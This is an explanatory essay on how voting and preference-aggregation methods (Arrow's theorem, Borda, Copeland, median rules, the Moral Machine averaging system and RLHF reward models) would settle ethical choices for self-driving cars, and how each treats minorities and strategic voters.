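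Following distances and speeds near a crosswalk have the same structure, so Arrow's problem does not arise in much of ordinary driving as long as the panel settles one quantity at a time. It does arise in the crash above, where the three options cannot be placed on a line in this way. The middle option would have to be no one's last choice, but each option is the last choice of a third of the citizens.

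Giving up social ordering is less promising, even for a designer who needs only a winner and not a full ranking, because in a cycle every option loses at least one comparison. The philosopher Allan Gibbard examined a weaker requirement, under which strict collective preferences must still be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) but ties need not be. He found that the only additional procedures this allows give each member of some group a veto. If carmakers and pedestrians' groups both held vetoes, a panel would rarely settle anything they disagreed about.

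Designers are most likely to give up the independence condition, perhaps without noticing, because a popular way of combining rankings, the Borda count, violates it. The Borda count gives the last option in each person's ranking no points, the option above it one point, and so on. Suppose 60 people out of 100 would rather the car braked than hit the wall, and 40 would rather it hit the wall. With only these two options, braking wins. Now suppose the car could also reach the pavement. The 60 rank the options brake, wall, pavement, while the 40 rank them wall, pavement, brake. Braking gets 120 points, the wall 140 and the pavement 40, so the car hits the wall. The result has changed even though nobody has changed their mind about braking and the wall, or ranked the pavement first.

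This would be awkward in a planner that generates a new list of candidate trajectories at every time step, since an option that the car never takes could change which of the others it picks. Borda's defenders can reply that the new option supplied information. The 40 put braking below even the pavement, which suggests that they strongly object to it. The Encyclopedia reports a similar argument from the political theorist Gerry Mackie, who thinks voters' views of Ralph Nader were relevant to whether Americans preferred Al Gore or George W. Bush in 2000. But a ranking is poor evidence of how strongly people object, since the 40 might consider all three options about equally bad.

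A better way to learn how strongly people feel is to ask them for more than the rankings Arrow considered. Each person could grade every option as good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the option with the highest median grade would win. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed that such grading can meet all of Arrow's conditions, once those conditions are restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow recognised that grades opened up possibilities his theorem had left out.

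Grading works only if people mean the same thing by the same words. If a safety engineer calls a one-in-a-million risk "acceptable" and a parent reserves that word for no risk at all, their grades may contain no more usable information than their rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies. The economist Amartya Sen found that numerical scores of how strongly each person feels don't avoid the impossibility either, unless one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's.

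### Three rules, three winners

Even when there is no cycle, reasonable rules can select different options from the same ballots. Here is an invented panel of 19 people voting on the same crash:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Brake | Wall | Pavement |
| 4 | Brake | Pavement | Wall |
| 2 | Wall | Brake | Pavement |
| 4 | Wall | Pavement | Brake |
| 6 | Pavement | Wall | Brake |

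Under the plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins. The Borda count adds up points for each option's places, here two for a first place and one for a second. Copeland's rule compares the options in pairs, adding a point to an option's score for each majority win and subtracting one for each loss.

| Rule | Brake | Wall | Pavement | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 7 | 6 | 6 | Brake |
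| Borda | 16 | 21 | 20 | Wall |
| Copeland | −2 | 0 | 2 | Pavement |

The plurality result is the hardest to defend because ten of the 19 members rank braking last, and it loses to each of the other two options in a direct vote. Borda pointed out this weakness of plurality voting in the eighteenth century.

The choice between the wall and the pavement is closer. The pavement beats both the wall and braking, but each by only 10 to 9, while the wall beats braking by 12 to 7. Condorcet thought that an option that beats every other should win, which favours the pavement. Borda thought that the margins should count too, and on his method the wall wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes this debate as unsettled, with philosophers and mathematicians still on both sides.

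An organiser should therefore announce the rule before seeing any ballots, then count the ballots under several rules. If every rule selects the same option, the losing side can't blame the counting method. If the results differ, as they do here, a headline that the panel chose to brake would be true only because of the rule used.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, look for conditions under which the choice of rule does not affect the decision. They first note that seven well-known rules can select an option and leave out another that a majority prefers to it. Majority cycles cause this problem. They then consider statistical models of a population in which the value a person places on each option is a random draw. If majorities in such a model never cycle, many of the standard rules select the same option,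 and a designer can defend a car's decision by citing the merits of all of them.

The model may not fit the people it describes. Suppose it draws each option's value from a bell curve with its own average. A majority then always favours the option with the higher average, so a cycle is impossible. If a designer fitted this model to the lane-keepers, life-counters and passenger-protectors, all three averages would be equal. The model would then imply that citizens split evenly on every pair of options, when they actually split two to one, and the cycle in their preferences would not appear in the model.

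### Gaining by misreporting

Voters may also misreport their rankings to get a result they prefer. In the Borda count above, the wall beats the pavement by 21 points to 20. If two of the six members whose order is pavement, wall, brake falsely rank the wall last, the wall drops to 19 points, braking rises to 18, and the pavement wins with 20. But if all six do this, braking, the option they all like least, wins with 22 points.

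When critics raised this objection, Borda reportedly replied that his method was meant for honest people. Two earlier advocates of the method, Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, recommended that voters first take an oath to tell the truth.

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any rule that accepts all possible rankings, always selects a single winner without using chance, and has at least three options that could each win under some set of ballots. Every such rule is either open to misreporting or a dictatorship.

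The risk that voters will misreport their views to change the result depends on who is voting. One respondent among two million can't expect to change the result, and few people would bother to work out which lie about a hypothetical crash would help them. The risk is higher on a panel of eight manufacturers and eight operators, because each of them has money at stake and can guess how the others will vote.

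Designers can reduce the danger of members misreporting their views by choosing questions with single-peaked preferences and taking the median answer. In the example of passing distances, the median is 1.5 metres and the average is 1.6. If the member who wants 2.5 metres claims to want 4, the average rises to 1.9, closer to what she wants, but the median doesn't change. She could move the median only by reporting less than 1.5, which would take the result further from what she wants. If the panel has an even number of members, the organisers can add a fixed "phantom" vote, such as the minimum distance in the highway code, to make the total odd.

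Random dictatorship, another strategy-proof rule, picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie has an effect only if the liar is picked, and she would then lose her first choice. If 60 percent of people want cars to brake and 40 percent want them to swerve, a fleet that drew a new person for each emergency would swerve in about 40 percent of emergencies, so the minority would have some influence. But the draw will occasionally pick someone whose view almost everyone else finds appalling.

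### Voting on the reasons

A panel that has to justify its decision may vote on the reasons as well as the decision. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora agree that the car should swerve if and only if swerving lowers expected deaths and shifting danger to an uninvolved person is permissible.

| | Swerving lowers expected deaths | Danger may be shifted | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
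| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each member of a group is consistent, the majority can accept both premises of an argument and reject the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, give every person the same influence, treat every proposition in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgements.

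A panel can restore consistency by letting some votes override others. Under a premise-based procedure, the members vote on the two reasons and the results determine the decision, so the car swerves. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the decision, so the car does not swerve.

The premise-based procedure produces reasons that a court or a bereaved family can examine, and it lets different people answer the two questions. Whether swerving lowers expected deaths is a factual question that crash data should settle. If the data show that it does, Cora has to change her answer, and the panel then favours swerving by two to one. If they show that it doesn't, nobody on the panel wants to swerve. Either result removes the dilemma before anyone votes on the moral question.

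This works only because one of the premises is factual. The premise-based procedure can even produce a decision that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three workers voting on whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device, and their example carries over to cars. Suppose the panel adds a third premise, that the car's injury estimates are reliable enough to act on, and each of the three members rejects a different premise. Each premise then passes by two votes to one, so the car swerves, although all three members think it should not. That result would be hard to present to the public as the panel's view.

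Premise-based voting also gives people a reason to misreport their beliefs. If Ben cares only about what the car does and wants it to stay in its lane, he can pretend to believe that swerving would not lower expected deaths. The premise then loses its majority and the car stays in its lane. He would gain nothing by lying in a direct vote on whether to swerve.

The conclusion-based procedure avoids both problems, but it gives the engineers a verdict without reasons. They would know that the panel opposes swerving in this crash, but not whether it would still oppose swerving if the pavement were empty. This is a serious drawback because software has to cover cases that no panel has considered.

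A panel could also endorse only those propositions that have very broad support. With three propositions, List and Pettit's threshold is more than two thirds of the votes. If fewer than a third of the members reject each proposition, then at least one member must accept all three, and since that member's views are consistent, so is the endorsed set. However, this rule leaves many questions unanswered, and Ana, Ben and Cora would endorse nothing.

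### Consistent scores and opposed scores

Some panels score the importance of aims instead of ranking options. Duleba and colleagues' stakeholder survey used a later version of the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. In the original method, participants compare aims in pairs and score how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (overwhelmingly more important). If safety scores 3 against comfort, comfort automatically scores 1/3 against safety.

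Suppose a respondent says that pedestrians' safety is 3 times as important as passengers' safety, and that passengers' safety is 3 times as important as travel time. To be perfectly consistent, she would have to say that pedestrians' safety is 9 times as important as travel time, but she says 3 (in the usual notation, a₁₂ = a₂₃ = a₁₃ = 3). The consistency ratio measures how serious this mismatch is.

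1. For each aim, multiply its scores against all three aims (including 1 against itself) and take the cube root. This gives 2.08 for pedestrians' safety, 1 for passengers' safety and 0.48 for travel time. Dividing by their total gives weights of 0.584, 0.281 and 0.135.
2. Multiply the scores for pedestrians' safety by the weights of the aims it was compared with, and add the results: 0.584 + 3 × 0.281 + 3 × 0.135 = 1.832. Dividing by the weight of pedestrians' safety gives about 3.14. The other two aims give the same figure. For a perfectly consistent respondent it would be exactly 3, the number of aims.
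3. Subtract 3 and divide by 2, which is one less than the number of aims. The result, about 0.07, is the consistency index.
4. Divide this by 0.58, the average index for three aims when the scores are random. The consistency ratio is about 0.12.

The usual limit is 0.1, so a researcher would ask this respondent to reconsider or drop her from the sample. Yet all her comparisons fit the same order of priorities, with pedestrians first, passengers second and travel time third. If her last score had been 4 instead of 3, her ratio would have been about 0.06 and she would have passed. If she had instead called travel time 3 times as important as pedestrians' safety, her priorities would have been circular and her ratio would have been about 1.15.

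Even a careful person can have cyclical preferences. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May compared people with such preferences to an electorate with a majority cycle. A single engineer might care about keeping to the lane, saving lives and protecting the passenger, and prefer whichever option does better on more of these criteria. If braking, the wall and the pavement rank on her three criteria as they did for the three groups of citizens, her preferences will form the same cycle. The philosopher Susan Hurley denied that Arrow's theorem makes such cycles inevitable for individuals, since a moral criterion's ranking is fixed in a way that a voter's isn't, and a method of weighing criteria doesn't have to handle every possible ranking. The engineer may therefore reach a consistent view if she thinks for longer, which is a reason to ask her again before discarding her answers.

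A low consistency ratio does not show that panellists agree. Suppose one panellist scores passengers' safety at 9 against pedestrians' safety, and another scores it at 1/9. The standard way to combine scores in this method is the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. Here it is 1, which makes the two aims equally important, although neither panellist believes they are. The ordinary average would be worse, because it would make each aim about 4.6 times as important as the other. With only two aims, each panellist makes a single comparison, which has no others to contradict, so both panellists and their combined score count as perfectly consistent.

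Two panellists who each thought the aims equally important would have produced the same combined score as the opposed pair. Equal weights would then reflect what both panellists believed, whereas for the opposed pair they are a compromise, like the "collective" setting that Tolksdorf and colleagues placed between their egoistic and altruistic cars. It may be a good compromise, since it counts every road user's risk alike, but the designer would have to defend it on those grounds and couldn't say that the panel believed in it.

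### Keeping only what everyone can accept

To avoid averages that nobody believes in, some logicians have looked for statements that all the stakeholders could accept. Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022) do this for simple if-then rules in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*. They treat each stakeholder's rules as incomplete, so that one person's rule can become an exception to another's. In their example, a police robot catches a child smoking in a supermarket. One stakeholder wants the robot to call the police about any illegal activity, while another wants it to call the parents if the offender is a child. The common ground keeps the rule about children and limits the other rule to adults.

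The same method could settle some arguments about driving. If one stakeholder wants the car to stay behind a slow cyclist and another wants it to overtake when the opposite lane is empty, the common ground is to overtake when the lane is empty and otherwise wait. Ozaki and colleagues prove that a common ground always exists, and that a computer can find it quickly, if the combined set has no redundant rules, no chains of rules that lead back to their starting point, and no outright conflicts. If any of these conditions fails, there may be no common ground.

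The last condition excludes the hardest cases. Two people who would treat exactly the same situation in opposite ways are in outright conflict, because neither rule is an exception to the other. The method also favours whoever writes the more specific rule. Suppose a pedestrians' group proposes that a car should brake for anyone in the road, and a manufacturer proposes that it should swerve instead if it is carrying a passenger. The common ground would apply the pedestrians' rule only to empty cars. Part of each proposal would survive, but the manufacturer's rule would apply on almost every journey.

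George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, extend the idea from rules to preferences. Suppose one visitor to the Moral Machine would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another visitor has the opposite preference. George and Ozaki suggest that both might accept a weaker statement, that saving the adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children with no dogs. The second visitor's original preference may have depended on the dogs.

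They define a middle ground as a set of statements that meets five requirements:

1. The statements can all be true together, and they rule something out.
2. If the stakeholders don't contradict each other, the middle ground is simply everything they said.
3. Each statement in it is compatible with each thing that any stakeholder said.
4. Each statement in it follows from what at least one stakeholder said.
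5. Nothing stronger meets the other four requirements.

Being compatible with what a person has said is a much weaker condition than being acceptable to her. The second visitor may care more about adults than children, and so reject the suggested compromise as soon as someone asks her about it. The compromise falls in the middle ground only because she hasn't yet said anything that excludes it.

There may also be several middle grounds that contradict each other. George and Ozaki prove this for people who compare outcomes one feature at a time, in order of importance. A rough version of their proof can be given with a traffic example. Dev would rather spare a cyclist than a pedestrian, and a passenger than an oncoming driver. Ella has the opposite preference in both cases. In one crash, the car can spare either the cyclist and the passenger or the pedestrian and the driver. Dev's views commit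 him to sparing the cyclist and the passenger. That choice is compatible with each of Ella's views on its own, since someone could put pedestrians above cyclists and still care most about passengers. It therefore belongs to one middle ground, and by the same reasoning the opposite choice belongs to another.

But Ella's two statements together commit her to sparing the pedestrian and the driver, so she must reject a verdict in the first of these "middle grounds". A designer who adopted that middle ground would be siding with Dev. George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground can conflict with several of a stakeholder's statements taken together, and they leave open whether a stricter definition would produce a unique middle ground. Requiring each statement in a middle ground to be compatible with everything each stakeholder said would rule out both verdicts and leave this crash undecided.

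Sometimes no middle ground exists. Suppose one stakeholder thinks that sparing the passenger alone is as good as sparing both the passenger and a pedestrian, and another thinks the same about sparing the pedestrian alone. Under George and Ozaki's definitions, the only consequences of either view that are compatible with the other are statements everyone already accepts, such as that sparing both people is better than sparing neither.

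It would at least be useful to know whether a middle ground exists before starting a long negotiation. George and Ozaki show that when people rank single features in order of importance, a computer can check this by testing only two statements per feature, or 18 for the nine factors of the Moral Machine. Writing out the whole middle ground with their algorithm could mean testing about 130,000 statements. They also accept that a middle ground may not be enough to make a decision, so engineers could still have to choose how the car behaves in the crash.

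## Learned models of respondents, and what averaging does to minorities

Voting rules and middle grounds start from people's views on particular options. But a car will meet combinations of people and manoeuvres that nobody has ranked, and it will have a fraction of a second to choose what to do. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to learn a model of each respondent from a few answers, and to use the models' predictions in place of the respondents' own judgments on new cases.

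Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website. They intended it as a last resort, for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and that the law doesn't settle. It has four steps:

1. Visitors compare pairs of outcomes. The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many of each of the 20 characters would die, and how many would die in total.
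2. A learning algorithm gives each visitor a preference vector, which is a list of 23 weights, one for each number. Multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding up the results gives that visitor's score for an outcome. The algorithm chooses the weights that make the visitor's actual choices most probable.
3. The system averages the 1.3 million vectors into one.
4. In an emergency, the car scores each available outcome with the average vector and takes the one with the highest score.

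The third step saves time, since a car couldn't run 1.3 million models before a crash. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the average vector comes closer than any other single vector to reproducing the mean of everyone's scores.

In an invented example with two visitors and three weights, the car must kill either two passengers or two pedestrians who are crossing illegally.

| | Weight per victim | Weight if pedestrians | Weight if crossing illegally | Score for killing passengers | Score for killing pedestrians |
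|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Gus | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.2 | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| Average | −1.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 |

If Fay and Gus voted, they would tie. Under the average vector, the car would kill the passengers, because Gus's scores are further apart than Fay's.

The system treats every choice as noisy, so these scores imply that Fay would choose the pedestrians 62 percent of the time and Gus would choose the passengers 90 percent of the time. It learns the size of the gap between a person's scores from how predictably that person chooses, so Gus's wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that he cares more. Someone who mechanically applies one rule gets large weights, while someone who finds both outcomes terrible and wavers gets small ones.

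### Why every common voting rule accepts the same winner

Three voting rules gave three different winners for the panel of 19 that chose between braking, the wall and the pavement. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule doesn't matter for their system. Their proof uses a relation they call swap-dominance. One option swap-dominates another if every ranking that puts the first above the second is at least as common as the same ranking with the two options exchanged. For braking to swap-dominate the wall, for example, the order brake, wall, pavement must be at least as common as wall, brake, pavement, and the same must hold for the other two pairs of rankings.

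This condition is hard to meet, and in the panel of 19, no option swap-dominates any other. But if one option swap-dominates all the rest, it wins or ties for first under every voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never makes an option do worse because it rose in someone's ranking. Plurality, Borda and Copeland are all such rules. In the averaged model, the option with the highest score always swap-dominates the others.

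That agreement comes from the averaged model and doesn't show that people agree. Suppose 60 people each score outcome A one point above outcome B, and 40 people each score B two points above A. Allowing for noise, about 51 percent of their answers would favour A, so A would win a vote. But the average vector puts B ahead by 0.2 points. An electorate simulated from that vector would consist of 100 noisy copies of one average person instead of two opposed groups. It would prefer B by 58 percent to 42, and every common voting rule would select B.

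Replacing the respondents with an averaged model also explains another attractive property of the system. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with the averaged model, adding an option that the car never takes can't change which of the others wins under Borda or Copeland, though it still could with the original respondents' rankings.

### How accurate the system is

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters whose true preference vectors they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, the learned vectors gave the same Borda winner as the true ones in 84.3 percent of cases when each voter made 30 comparisons. This rose to 92.4 percent when each voter made 100 comparisons. With 20 features instead of ten, and 30 comparisons per voter, it fell from 84.3 to 74.6 percent.

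The real data are sparser than any of these. Moral Machine visitors made about 14 comparisons each, and each vector has 23 weights, so many very different vectors will usually fit one visitor's choices perfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues recognise that 14 may be too few, and point to later work that predicts choices better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. This method probably disadvantages people with unusual views, because it fills the gaps in their answers with what most other people prefer.

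To test the averaging step, the researchers compared the average vector's choice with the Borda winner from rankings sampled from the individual models. In the main simulation, with ten features and five options, the two choices agreed more often as the number of voters grew, rising to 93.9 percent of cases. With the Moral Machine data, the choices agreed in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and 95.1 percent with ten.

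These percentages measure how much the averaging loses, not whether the car would do what people want. Nobody knows what 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in the test cases, so the benchmark is built from the learned models. A high overall figure can also hide failures in close cases. If 90 percent of the test cases were lopsided and always matched, an overall figure of 98.2 percent would mean that only 82 percent of the rest matched. The simulations don't help with this either, because the simulated voters' weights all varied around a single typical set, with no opposed camps.

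Noothigattu and colleagues list other limits. Visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, although the researchers expect much of that noise to cancel out. Letting a car consider gender or profession is contentious, and the data contain nothing about probabilities or degrees of injury. They also suggest summarising the population with a mixture of several models instead of one. That could represent opposed groups separately, but their proof that the voting rules agree would no longer apply.

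### What share of disputes a minority wins

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out what averaging does when a population is divided. Their model has two groups. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector, and the two vectors are equally long. A disputed case is a pair of options that the groups rank in opposite order. They ask how many disputed cases the minority wins.

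Suppose 70 percent of people care only about the number of deaths, and 30 percent care only about protecting uninvolved people, such as the café customer in the earlier street case. The two groups' vectors are at right angles. The difference between two options is also a vector, and a group prefers the first option if that vector is within 90 degrees of the group's own. Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference is equally likely to point in any direction. Two groups whose vectors are θ degrees apart then disagree in θ/180 of all cases, so these two groups disagree half the time.

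The average vector lies between the two arrows. Whenever it disagrees with the majority it must agree with the minority, so the minority wins angle(majority, average)/180 of all cases. Dividing this by the proportion of cases in dispute gives a simple formula:

minority's share of disputed cases = angle(majority, average) ÷ angle(majority, minority)

If the minority is a fraction α of the population and θ is the angle between the two groups, the angle φ between the majority and the average satisfies tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ). For the 30 percent who want to protect uninvolved people, θ is 90 degrees, so tan φ is 0.3/0.7 and φ is about 23 degrees. They win 23/90 of the disputes, or about 26 percent. If the groups were 150 degrees apart, φ would be about 19 degrees and the minority would win only 12.5 percent.

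| Angle between groups | Cases in dispute | Won by a 10% minority | Won by a 30% minority | Won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 8.7% | 28.3% | 39.0% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

The minority always gets less than its proportional share, and it gets least when it disagrees most, because averaging takes account of how far apart each group's scores for the two options are. A 30 percent minority wins a dispute only if the gap between its scores is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the majority's gap. When the groups' preferences are at right angles, many disputes matter far more to one group than to the other, so the minority can win some of them. When their preferences are almost opposed, disputes that matter a great deal to the minority usually matter about as much to the majority, so the minority rarely reaches that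 threshold.

Whether this is unfair depends on the standard. In a population of two uniform groups, a separate majority vote on every case would give the minority nothing, so honest averaging gives it more than ordinary voting would. Someone who thinks a car should weigh strength of feeling might also accept a less than proportional share for the minority. But the result would be hard to present as a compromise to a minority at 150 degrees. Including the cases on which everyone agrees, the car would do what the majority wants about 90 percent of the time and what the minority wants 27 percent.

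### When a group exaggerates

The figures above assume honest answers. Feffer and colleagues also let each group report any vector of the standard length, assuming each wants the average to point as close as possible to its true preferences. They prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly where the majority wants.

In the café example, the majority doesn't care about uninvolved people. If it answers honestly, the average vector gives protecting them a weight of 0.3. If it instead pretends to want them endangered, reporting a weight of 0.90 on avoiding deaths and −0.43 on protecting uninvolved people, the average weight on protecting them is 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is zero. The minority, which answered honestly, then wins no disputes instead of 26 percent of them, and it could not have done better by reporting anything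 else.

This pair of reports is a pure equilibrium, meaning that neither group chooses its report at random and neither could do better by changing its report alone. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case whenever such an equilibrium exists. One exists exactly when the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). The limit is about 155 degrees for a 30 percent minority and 138 degrees for a 40 percent minority. Beyond that limit, one group always has a reason to revise its report, and the car's policy could depend on when the organisers stop accepting revisions.

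Feffer and colleagues argue that groups needn't conspire to get these results if individuals know the size of each group and the direction of the average. That is a lot to know, and one visitor among 1.3 million has almost no influence on the average. The danger is more realistic on a small panel of manufacturers, insurers and pedestrians' groups that set weights directly. The real system also has a weakness that the model leaves out, because Noothigattu and colleagues' vectors have no fixed length. A group could therefore gain influence by coaching its members to apply one rule rigidly in every answer.

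### The median and random dictatorship

Taking the median made a panel's choice of passing distance harder to manipulate. The closest equivalent for preference vectors is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle weight on each feature separately. According to work that Feffer and colleagues cite, no individual can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, although a coordinated group sometimes can. But the rule is worse for the minority than averaging. When everyone within each of two groups has the same preferences, more than half of the reported weights on every feature belong to the majority, so the median is the majority's vector.

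Random dictatorship follows the preferences of one person chosen at random, so the minority's chance of deciding the outcome is proportional to its size. The next table compares the methods for a 30 percent minority.

| Method | Disputes won at 90° | Disputes won at 150° |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | 0% | 0% |
| Averaging, honest reports | 26% | 12.5% |
| Averaging, strategic reports | 0% | 0% |
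| Coordinate-wise median | 0% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 30% | 30% |

The last row is an average over many draws. If a single draw decided for the whole fleet, the minority would have a 30 percent chance of winning every dispute and a 70 percent chance of winning none. Feffer and colleagues mention the common objection that a random draw leaves too much to chance, especially for momentous decisions. They doubt that any aggregation method can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and want people to be able to debate those values as well.

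### If the groups are mixed and the crashes lopsided

Feffer and colleagues chose uniform groups to keep the analysis simple, and say that the problems don't disappear when members of a group differ. That seems right, but the percentages can change a lot, because averaging favours groups whose members think alike. Suppose the 30 percent minority is split over some unrelated feature, with half its members' vectors pointing 60 degrees to one side of the group's overall direction and half 60 degrees to the other. Their differences cancel out, so the group's average vector is half as long as one member's. Against a uniform majority at right angles, the minority would then win about 13 percent of the disputes between the two groups' overall directions, instead of 26 percent. If the majority were split in this way and the minority were uniform, the minority would win about 45 percent.

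Variation among respondents could also make the median less harsh on minorities. If the majority is evenly divided over how much passengers' safety should count, minority members may hold the middle position and so set the median.

The assumption that disputes are equally likely to point in any direction matters at least as much. In the café example, with honest reports, the average vector puts a weight of 0.7 on each death and 0.3 on endangering an uninvolved person, so the minority wins whenever protecting that person would add fewer than about 0.43 expected deaths. In the original street case, steering into the wall instead of the café adds only 0.03 expected deaths, so the car hits the wall, as the minority wants. A 30 percent minority would win every dispute if all were like that one, and none if each involved at least one extra death. Designers would need to know which conflicts occur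 on the road before they could predict any group's share of wins.

The worst figures may not apply to demographic groups. In the Moral Machine results, the groups that Awad and colleagues compared leaned the same way on all nine preferences, and vectors whose weights all have the same signs are less than 90 degrees apart. If visitors' preference vectors follow this pattern, a 30 percent demographic minority would win between 26 and 30 percent of disputes under the model's other assumptions. People united by an unusual opinion, such as that a car should never swerve at anyone, are the most likely to lose out.

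### What happens when developers pool the answers

Chatbot developers also use pairwise choices, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly. In 2026, researchers applied human feedback to a vehicle controller. Developers usually assume that a person prefers response y to response z with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))), where r is the reward model's score. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the one Noothigattu and colleagues used. The main difference is that chatbot developers usually fit one set of scores to everybody's comparisons instead of a separate vector for each person.

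Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about a grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer users lose information they need to pay for college.

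Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each option any score. An option's Borda count here is how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The count doesn't directly reflect how strongly people feel, so the sixty residents who mildly preferred faster cars outside a school would outweigh the forty who were strongly against them. The researchers add that giving more weight to extreme preferences can also be dangerous, and that people may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as they do under any Borda count.

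Many prominent projects discard even more information by replacing the individual answers to each comparison with the majority's answer before training, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). The reward model then follows Copeland's rule and treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover average strength of feeling from pooled comparisons. Part of the difficulty is that one answer per person is too little. Halpern and colleagues explain that a population in which nobody cares can produce the same 50–50 split as one with two fiercely opposed halves. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell such populations apart, if the organisers record which answers came from the same person. The Moral Machine's 14 answers per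 visitor are enough for this kind of analysis, but too few to learn each visitor's 23 weights.

A developer can also capture disagreement with distributional preference learning, a method proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues in which the model gives each option a range of possible scores. They tested it on data in which some people had judged chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labelling which judgments were which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. A version of the new method that judged each answer by the bottom end of its range did so 13 percent of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. A car that chose manoeuvres this way would avoid options that some people find appalling, but a very small group with extreme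 views could gain something close to a veto.

### Duplicate options and overruled agreement

In the earlier example with 100 voters, adding the pavement as a third option changed the Borda winner from braking to hitting the wall. If the planner instead listed the wall twice, at slightly different angles, the duplicate would change the winner in the same way and the car would hit the wall.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider this a serious flaw for chatbots, which often produce near-identical responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours. Someone still has to define closeness. This is easier for trajectories than for sentences, but two paths half a metre apart may differ only in comfort or in whether they hit a cyclist. *Enforcing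 Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most work connecting social choice with AI alignment treats options as unrelated items, and instead studies a setting with distances between them.

A reward model can even contradict a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score each option as a weighted sum of its features. It proves that the standard ways of fitting such a model to pooled comparisons, including Bradley–Terry, will sometimes rank y above x although everyone prefers x. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. If everyone agrees about two options that are almost identical, getting that pair wrong adds little to the model's total error, and the weights that get it wrong may fit the large, disputed differences better.

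Averaging individual vectors doesn't have this flaw. If x scores higher than y under every person's vector, it also does under the average vector. This is an advantage of Noothigattu and colleagues' approach, though it depends on learning each person's vector accurately.

Ge and colleagues also test for pairwise majority consistency. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options, and the model can produce that ranking, then it should. The standard methods fail this test too. The researchers design a method based on Copeland's rule that passes both tests. It considers only the options that some set of weights could put first without overruling a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the most pairwise wins. It then fills the remaining places in the same way. The researchers stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform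 existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a learning algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than the standard linear model does, on both real and synthetic data.

Meeting these conditions would not help a minority. In Feffer and colleagues' model, the majority group's ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, so any method that satisfies majority consistency must adopt that ranking. The minority would then win none of the disputed cases, compared with 26 percent under averaging when both groups report honestly and their preference vectors are at right angles. A designer who wants both majority consistency and some minority influence will have to compromise on one.

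### Modelling groups separately

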